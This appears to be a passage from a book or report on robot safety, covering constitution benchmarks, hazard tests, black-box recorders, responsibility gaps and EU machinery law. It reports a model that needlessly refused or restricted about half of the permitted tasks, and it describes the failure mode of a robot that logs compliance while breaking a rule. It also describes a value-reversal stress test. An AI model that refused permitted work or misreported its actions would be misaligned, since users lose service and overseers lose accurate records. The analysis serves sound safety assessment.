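A foundation model, a large model trained on broad collections of text or images, has already learned many human judgements about what is dangerous or rude. A robot constitution draws on these judgements. It is a list of principles in ordinary language that the designer puts before the model's instructions, and the model uses it to judge each proposed action. The model has to interpret these principles itself, whereas engineers turn SLEEC rules into triggers and responses.

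*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests such judgements with three kinds of question.

- Images: a model takes a photo of an ordinary room and proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator adds it, and the model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene. Another set, collected by hand, needs a close look at the picture, as with "Place finger under this".
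- Injuries: a model turns reports from American emergency departments into situations. In one, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline gets the instruction to forget the guard.
- Dilemmas: a model writes ethical problems, some of them based on science fiction.

The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions and answers, but the scores depend on the 1,140 that people labelled.

The same process generates the constitutions. For each bad situation, the model writes a rule that would have prevented it. Software then merges overlapping rules. It can also amend a rule by generating a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to cover that case, and repeating. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended version lets the robot minimise harm instead.

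#### What the 84.3 percent means

Alignment here is how often the model's judgment of whether an instruction is undesirable matches people's labels. Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions and reported a best score of 84.3 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 58.6 percent for the same model without a constitution. Both figures are averages of two tests. In one, the model answers normally. In the other, it is instructed to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow strictly any constitution it has.

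| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the reversed test, in which a model without a constitution is told to give wrong answers and has nothing else to follow. In normal use, the winning constitution gains only 4.1 points, and a two-line constitution does slightly better. The 4.1-point gain is also hard to interpret, because the model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others were asked whether it violated the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the first question is more ambiguous. Choosing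 the best of 339 constitutions also makes the winner's score a little higher than it would be on new questions.

Long constitutions seem useful mainly as protection against a model that someone has tampered with. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whatever values the model has. But a constitution of 298,000 characters is as long as a short novel, so few hospital managers would read it, and it slows the model down. Amending a constitution can also make it worse. Ten rounds of amendments lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent.

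In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution correctly rejected using a knife on someone's hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile objects.

Sermanet and colleagues propose running the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks commands before they reach the robot's body. This is essentially an ethical governor that works on text. They tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands. A second model with no constitution caught all seven once they prompted it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. The independent check may therefore matter more than the text of the constitution.

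#### Better behaved than fictional robots

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) takes its questions from 824 works, mostly science fiction but also some books about real AI. A model recalled moments in these works when a machine made an important decision, and wrote alternative decisions. People then labelled 264 answers to 51 questions. The model agreed with them 79.4 percent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 percent with one based on other science fiction. The machines in the original stories did what people wanted only 21.2 percent of the time.

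The comparison with fiction is fun but shows very little, because stories about well-behaved robots tend to be dull. The test is also easy. One question is whether an AI should turn humanity into paperclips, and the evaluation kept only answers on which all the human judges agreed. On the ASIMOV benchmark, a constitution of 128 science-fiction rules scored 83.9 percent in normal use, almost the same as no constitution.

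### Tests on images, video and the robot's own limits

Models do worse when they have to see the danger or take account of a particular body. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a second version of ASIMOV. Given a written scenario, the three best models picked the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average, but no model scored above 74 percent at judging how an action would change the risk. With video instead of text, accuracy in recognising risks fell by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

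Another part of the test gave each model a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked it to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, and made the most mistakes about grippers. These results support Salehi's emphasis on the body, because the same box can be safe for one robot and too heavy for another. But Jindal and colleagues found that extra training on just 200 examples brought a robotics model's violation rate below that of every other model they tested, so a model can learn at least some of a body's limits from descriptions and pictures.

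Google DeepMind's newer robotics models, released in July 2026, have to act on such judgements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for a reasoning model that sends instructions to a separate model controlling the motors. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses tasks that break the robot's operating limits, stops the robot when a person comes too close or hardware fails, avoids giving the motor model tasks it probably can't do, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear.

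*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new reasoning model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare, which would exclude the rehabilitation arm.

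#### Knowing the risk and choosing what to do

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks with images from generated video. Each model must choose one of six responses: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, go ahead with precautions, recover from a mistake, or call a person. It must also explain the risk and propose a suitable next action. A decision counts as complete only if all the parts that apply are right.

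The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made complete decisions in 56.1 percent of single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of tasks showing a sequence of events. On single images, it chose the right kind of response 72.6 percent of the time, and its score dropped mostly because it proposed unsuitable actions. When three additional experts relabelled some of the single-image tasks, their majority choice of response matched the official one 94 percent of the time, so the model still has a lot of room to improve.

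It mostly erred on the side of caution. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it refused, questioned or restricted 49.2 percent of the single-image tasks that it could simply have carried out. A care robot that behaved this way would rarely follow an instruction to hurt someone, but it would often call a nurse when it didn't need to.

Training can make a robot more likely to hand people mistakes it could fix by itself. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, which raised its rate of complete decisions on the sequences from 13.1 to 27.4 percent. But of the mistakes the robot could have fixed by itself, the share it handed to a person rose from 7.1 to 55.6 percent.

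### When the right answer doesn't reach the motors

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models learn what not to do when people show them only safe tasks. It pairs tasks that need almost the same movement, such as handing a baby something harmless or something dangerous.

On a real Franka arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby, a model trained only on safe demonstrations completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the unsafe ones. The model had learned how to hand things over without learning when it shouldn't, and in simulation its success on unsafe tasks rose with its skill.

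Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of examples in which the robot approaches the objects and backs away. The share of unsafe tasks that the real arm completed fell to 0.4 percent, and its performance on safe tasks barely changed. This is an impressive improvement, although the software generated these refusals from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in the pairs that looked or sounded most alike. A real hospital will have many such pairs, since the wrong pill can look identical to the right one.

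They also tried using a separate model as a judge that could stop the arm. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away someone's valuables.

A model can even describe a danger correctly and then move as if it weren't there. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1 percent of its planned paths ran into the obstacle. A simple program could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal signals, so the model had not missed it.

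In one comparison, the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane. The share of written reasoning that favoured stopping rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the model's planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Its recent speed had far more influence on the plan. If a care robot's reasoning had as little effect on its movements, a perfect score on a constitution test would not protect anyone.

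### What people's behaviour and judgements leave out

Behaviour shows habits as well as values. If a resident never asks for help with her shoes, she may value her independence or be embarrassed, or perhaps nobody came the last time she asked. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A designer therefore has to give a robot assumptions about human mistakes before it can learn human values.

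Defenders of value learning can fairly reply that people face the same problem with each other and usually manage. But people manage partly by asking, and they share much background that a robot has to get elsewhere.

People also disagree. Jindal and colleagues dropped questions on which their raters had low agreement, which makes the answers more reliable but removes the cases where a robot most needs guidance. Suppose 60 percent of residents are happy for a robot to enter while they sleep. A robot trained on the majority answer would enter every room and score better than one that hesitated. A care home can reduce this problem by learning each resident's preferences separately, although it would then have much less data to learn from for each one.

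Serious harms are mostly missing from the data. Cercola and colleagues point out that recordings of driving contain few cases in which a moving car must brake for a stationary obstacle in its path, because human drivers usually avoid that situation. Robot demonstrations have the same gap, since people don't stage dangerous acts, such as handing a baby a knife, to record them. Jindal and colleagues and Cui and colleagues use generated images and videos because these can help fill the gap, but a person or a model must still specify the accident first.

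### Learning within fixed limits

Many of these problems are less dangerous if learning can change the robot's behaviour only within limits that people have set. In the lift example, a therapist could set a maximum height of 0.5 metres. If an overconfident patient pushed her hand up to 0.6, the update would lower θ to 7.8, which without the maximum would make the robot lift to 0.64 metres next time. The maximum would keep the lift to 0.5, but she could still teach the robot to stop lower.

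A fixed limit can also correct a model whose actions don't follow its own reasoning. Cercola and colleagues left the driving model's weights unchanged and added a penalty for running into the obstacle while the model was generating its path. (They call this penalty an energy, but it isn't physical energy.) When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent. In 24 simulated drives that required braking, the car hit the stopped vehicle 13 times without the penalty and never with it. In another set of scenes, the penalty used a position estimated from the model's own internal signals, and the share of bad paths still fell from 65.0 to 11.7 percent. The model already had most of the information it needed and could brake, so the penalty only had to make its path depend on that information.

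Other designs put the limit outside the model. *CT-SAFR* (2026) combines a language model with a separate checker that keeps the robot more than 1.5 metres from active workers and 0.8 metres from stationary ones, whatever the language model outputs. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also combines a model's reasoning about safety with lower-level systems that avoid collisions. The energy filter of Califano and colleagues could enforce such a limit on a rehabilitation arm.

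Hybrids work best for limits that a robot can measure, such as distance, speed and force. To protect a patient's dignity, the robot would still have to rely on written rules that stand in for dignity and on what it had learned about her, and it would have to stop when she told it to.

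## Testing the finished robot and settling who answers for it

A hospital that buys a robot can rarely examine its training data or the weights in its planner, and a patient never can, so both depend on someone testing the finished machine. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, points out that tests designed for software are not enough. The assessor also has to check the mechanical parts, the hazards, whether the robot can stop safely, and whether a person could override it in time.

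### An assessor's procedure

An assessor could work in six steps, shown here for the rehabilitation arm and the patient's right to stop it.

1. State the claim. No test could refute "the robot respects patients". A test could refute "when a patient says stop, the arm stops lifting within half a second and keeps supporting her". A common failure is to claim that a robot behaves well and then offer evidence that it reasons well, such as a score on written dilemmas. The sign is that the evidence would be the same if the arm had never moved.
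2. Gather evidence for each kind of constraint. For energy, the assessor measures force and pressure on a dummy and compares them with clinical limits, or with the ISO contact limits for a factory robot. For social norms, she watches whether people stiffen or step aside. For ethics, she stages refusals, including quiet ones and ones that come late in a lift. The failure is a good result on one constraint that hides a bad result on another, and the sign is a single overall score.
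3. Test at the edges of the intended use. The EU's Machinery Regulation, published on EUR-Lex (2026), makes manufacturers plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". The edges therefore include a patient who leans on the arm to stand up, as well as the heaviest patient and the lowest battery charge. The failure is a group of people whom the robot serves badly, and the sign is that errors cluster. If the arm misses 3 of 500 stop commands, its failure rate is 0.6 percent. But if all three came from the 20 trials with slurred speech, it misses 15 percent of those, and many people slur their speech after a stroke.
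4. Inject sensor faults. The assessor unplugs the microphone, freezes the camera image, adds a constant error to the force sensor and cuts the power. The failure is a robot that treats an old reading as a new one. The sign is that its movements and its reported confidence stay the same when the microphone goes dead.
5. Compare the logs with what happened. The assessor films the trials and measures forces with instruments that are not part of the robot. The failure is a robot that breaks a rule and records that it complied. The sign is a mismatch, for instance a clear "stop" on the video and no refusal in the log.
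6. Repeat the trials after every model update. The failure is an update that improves one ability and damages another, and the sign is that the new version fails trials the old one passed. The assessor should also add new trials each time, because developers may tune a robot to the ones they have seen.

The fault tests matter partly because no robot will recognise everything. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the roboticist Michael Milford argues that a slightly less accurate system that can detect its own uncertainty is often much better than a more accurate one that can't. A robot that detects the dead microphone can at least stop the exercise and call the therapist.

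### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the arm obeys every stop command in the test. If it misses each command with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants enough trials that an arm this bad would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

She needs 2,995 trials without a missed stop to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the robot misses fewer than 1 stop in 1,000. At two minutes each, the trials take about 100 hours. If she decides beforehand to tolerate one miss, she needs about 4,740 trials.

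The 95 percent means that an arm with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. An arm that passes does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many bad arms makers submit.

A standard of one missed stop in 1,000 is also not very demanding. In a clinic where patients say "stop" 20 times a day, it allows one miss every 50 days. To support a claim of one miss in ten years, the assessor would need about 219,000 trials without a miss, which would take 7,300 hours.

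The formula assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions the robot will meet. If ten actors perform all 3,000 trials, and missed stops depend mainly on the speaker's voice, the assessor has in effect tested only ten voices. An arm that fails for a quarter of all voices could still stop correctly for all ten.

Conditions can also change after the test. In the example above, slurred speech made up 4 percent of the trials. On a stroke ward where 40 percent of commands are slurred, the same arm would miss 6 percent of stops instead of 0.6 percent.

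An update changes the arm itself, so the count of clean trial hours has to start again unless the maker can show that the update didn't change the relevant software. A company that updates its robot every month might need 100 hours of clean trials after each update for this claim alone.

In a paper with colleagues, the computer scientist Michael Fisher says regulators should require stronger verification than probabilistic estimates for critical uses. But even a proof about the arm's choices can't show that the speech recogniser will pick up a particular patient's "stop", so the trials are still needed.

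### The ethical black box

When a robot hurts someone despite such tests, an investigator has to reconstruct what it sensed and decided. Alan Winfield, who worked on the consequence engine, and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for one. The box stores time-stamped sensor readings, each motor's commanded and actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

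Suppose the arm has strained a patient's shoulder. If the software commanded a height of 0.5 metres and the arm went to 0.6, the investigator should look at the motors. If the software commanded 0.6, she needs to find out why. A sound recording can show whether the microphone picked up the patient's "stop", and the decision record can show whether the robot treated it as a refusal. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* adds that the box should store the internal states of the ethical governor, so investigators can find out why it allowed the wrong action. The investigator also needs the software version and someone to question. The draft standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person.

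The draft is much weaker on the contents of the log. Sensor readings, motor positions and decisions are all optional, so a box could comply while storing little more than the time. Each record carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which can reveal accidental damage. But the draft doesn't call for a cryptographic one, so someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

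#### A staged accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the black box in a mock warehouse. A volunteer playing a worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton. In the story, Paul scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, Paul is lifting boxes alone when one falls on his face and knocks him out. Two investigators who had not watched the enactment interviewed the witnesses and studied the log, which held 12 readings per second.

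The colleague claimed that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. The log recorded no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him. But the log had no data from the exoskeleton's muscle sensors because of a real fault that day, so the investigators had little confidence in this finding.

The investigators were far more confident about the second accident. All the readings had dropped to zero at once, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power while Paul was lifting a box. The organisers had actually cut the power for his safety, at a moment when he wasn't moving a box. The log correctly showed the power loss, but the investigators must have got the idea that it happened mid-lift from the witnesses. They recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a design that doesn't freeze under load when the power fails.

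One set of readings per second would be far too slow to capture a collision. The length of the recording matters too. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough for a crash, but a patient might notice a strained shoulder only the next morning, or complain a week later that the arm ignored her. Longer recordings would capture more of her private life, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open how to protect privacy.

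### The responsibility gap

Even with a perfect log of what a robot did, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know what it would do and could control it. When a learning machine does something unforeseeable, neither its maker nor its operator meets this condition. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap.

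Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the system might attack the wrong targets, and unfair to blame the commander if the aircraft chose its own targets. Blaming the aircraft achieves nothing, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, since someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

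*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) draws on work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who think the responsibility gap is four problems rather than one. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people involved, no public body that can explain it to citizens, or nobody who felt obliged to prevent the harm. A black-box recorder helps with the two problems of explanation but can't make anyone blameworthy.

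#### Dividing the duties

The most common reply to Matthias is that the people around a robot have duties long before an accident. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, calls for a clear chain of responsibility that links a machine's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer. Such a chain would apply, for example, if an update made the arm's speech recogniser worse at slurred speech and the arm then missed a stroke patient's "stop".

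| Who | Duty | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Decide what the arm does when it is unsure what it heard | Choosing "carry on lifting" |
| Maker | Test each update and tell clinics what changed | Testing only with clear speech |
| Operator (the therapist) | Watch the patient and be ready to stop the arm | Leaving the room |
| Owner (the clinic) | Train the staff and give them time to supervise | Assigning six arms to one therapist |

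This probably covers most accidents, because somebody has usually neglected something. It doesn't answer Matthias completely, since all four could take reasonable care and the arm could still fail in a way nobody foresaw. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may deserve it for an unforeseeable side effect of a medicine. Product liability law can still make the maker pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless. That may be all a patient with a strained shoulder needs. It is a much less satisfying answer to Sparrow, whose concern is responsibility for a killing.

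Dividing the duties can also make it easier for each party to blame another. If the maker tested too little and the therapist left the room, each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the injury. Someone therefore has to write down each party's duties before the robot arrives.

### Meaningful human control

Another reply is that designers should prevent the gap. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system.

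- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

An arm that moves by itself can meet both conditions, because neither requires a person to steer it. Having a therapist press "approve" every few seconds may not be enough to meet either one if she doesn't understand the screen she is relying on.

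An assessor can test tracking by changing one reason at a time. The arm should behave differently if the patient refuses or the therapist shortens the session, but not if the patient has a foreign accent. To test tracing, the assessor has to question people, for example by asking the therapist what the arm will do if its microphone fails. If nobody at the clinic or the manufacturer can answer, the arm fails the condition, however well it performed in the trials.

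Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons should count when they conflict, such as when the patient wants to stop and the therapist wants to finish. Tracing could be satisfied on paper by a clinic that names a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The therapist watching six robot arms may understand each of them perfectly and still be unable to reach the right one in time. The assessor should therefore also measure how long she takes to stop an arm while busy with another patient.

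### Whether to call the robot responsible

The gap would also close if the robot itself were responsible, though few recent writers defend this outright. Salehi's 2025 theory comes close, since it places ethics in the structure of the machine, and Fisher referred to "the responsibility that our robots have" in a talk at the 2023 seminar. The best argument for calling robots responsible is practical. If a specification makes the robot responsible for detecting falls, the assessor has something definite to test, and the designer can't quietly leave the whole job to a nurse.

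Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, argue that when we treat a robot as a moral agent, we demand less from the people and institutions behind it, and in the end nobody is accountable. Küçükuncular similarly worries about moral stories replacing clear accountability. Robots may be especially likely to attract such stories because their gaze, closeness and touch encourage people to see a mind in them.

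The evidence for this worry is incomplete. Cheng and Zhang cite an experiment in which people blamed robots when an interaction failed. To support the worry, a study would also have to find that participants blamed the humans less as a result, because someone who blames the arm may blame the clinic just as much.

Both sides can be right, depending on the document. "Responsible for detecting falls" is useful in a specification, where it describes a task. In an accident report, "the robot was responsible" is acceptable as a statement about the cause, as long as the report also names whoever had to make sure the robot could detect the fall.

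### What EU law requires of makers

The law already assigns many of these duties. A company that puts a robot on the EU market today must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Annex III of the Regulation contains several requirements that matter for robots (EUR-Lex).

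- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- A power failure must not create a hazard. The exoskeleton that froze under load would have trouble with this one.
- The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, in ways that could create a hazard.
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
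- Such a machine must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. For all machinery, a log of safety software versions must be available for five years after each upload.
- Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

If the machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an outside body also has to assess that part. "Self-evolving" most clearly describes a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. It fits less well for a model that the maker trains once and then freezes, although such a model can also fail to detect a person.

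The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A robot that gently lifts a person who has refused injures nobody, so Annex III offers little protection against this beyond the duty to obey a stop command. The Annex requires makers to address the psychological stress of working with a machine, but it has nothing as specific as the limits on emotional dependence in China's proposed standard.

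#### A record that the injured person may not see

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

Under Annex III, the maker of a self-evolving forklift will have to provide for such a record. But the data serve "exclusively" to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the annex. This clause gives the driver no right to see the data. An accident inquiry needs much the same data as the authority, so the law requires something close to a black box without giving access to the people who most urgently need answers.

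Manufacturers have objected to part of the record-keeping. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone several provisions, including the log of software versions, because the technical standards would arrive too late. The amendments the EU adopted in July do not include this delay.

#### The AI Act's detour

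The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes some AI safety components in products. The duties cover areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. They were due to apply directly to machinery, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, removed that direct application. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

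For up to 18 months after January 2027, robot makers will have to follow Annex III but not the additional AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani call this period a limbo. Makers may use technical standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. Their concern is justified for training data, because Annex III sets no requirements for it and a brake that fails to recognise people may well do so because of its training data. The concern is less justified for logging, stopping and limits on learning, which Annex III already covers.

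The rehabilitation arm is treated differently because medical devices stay on the AI Act's direct list. If its AI counts as high-risk, the duties apply to it directly from 2 August 2028. But a maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before that date can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A maker with an older arm that often misses slurred speech would therefore have a reason to leave the design alone, since a significant improvement would trigger the full set of duties.
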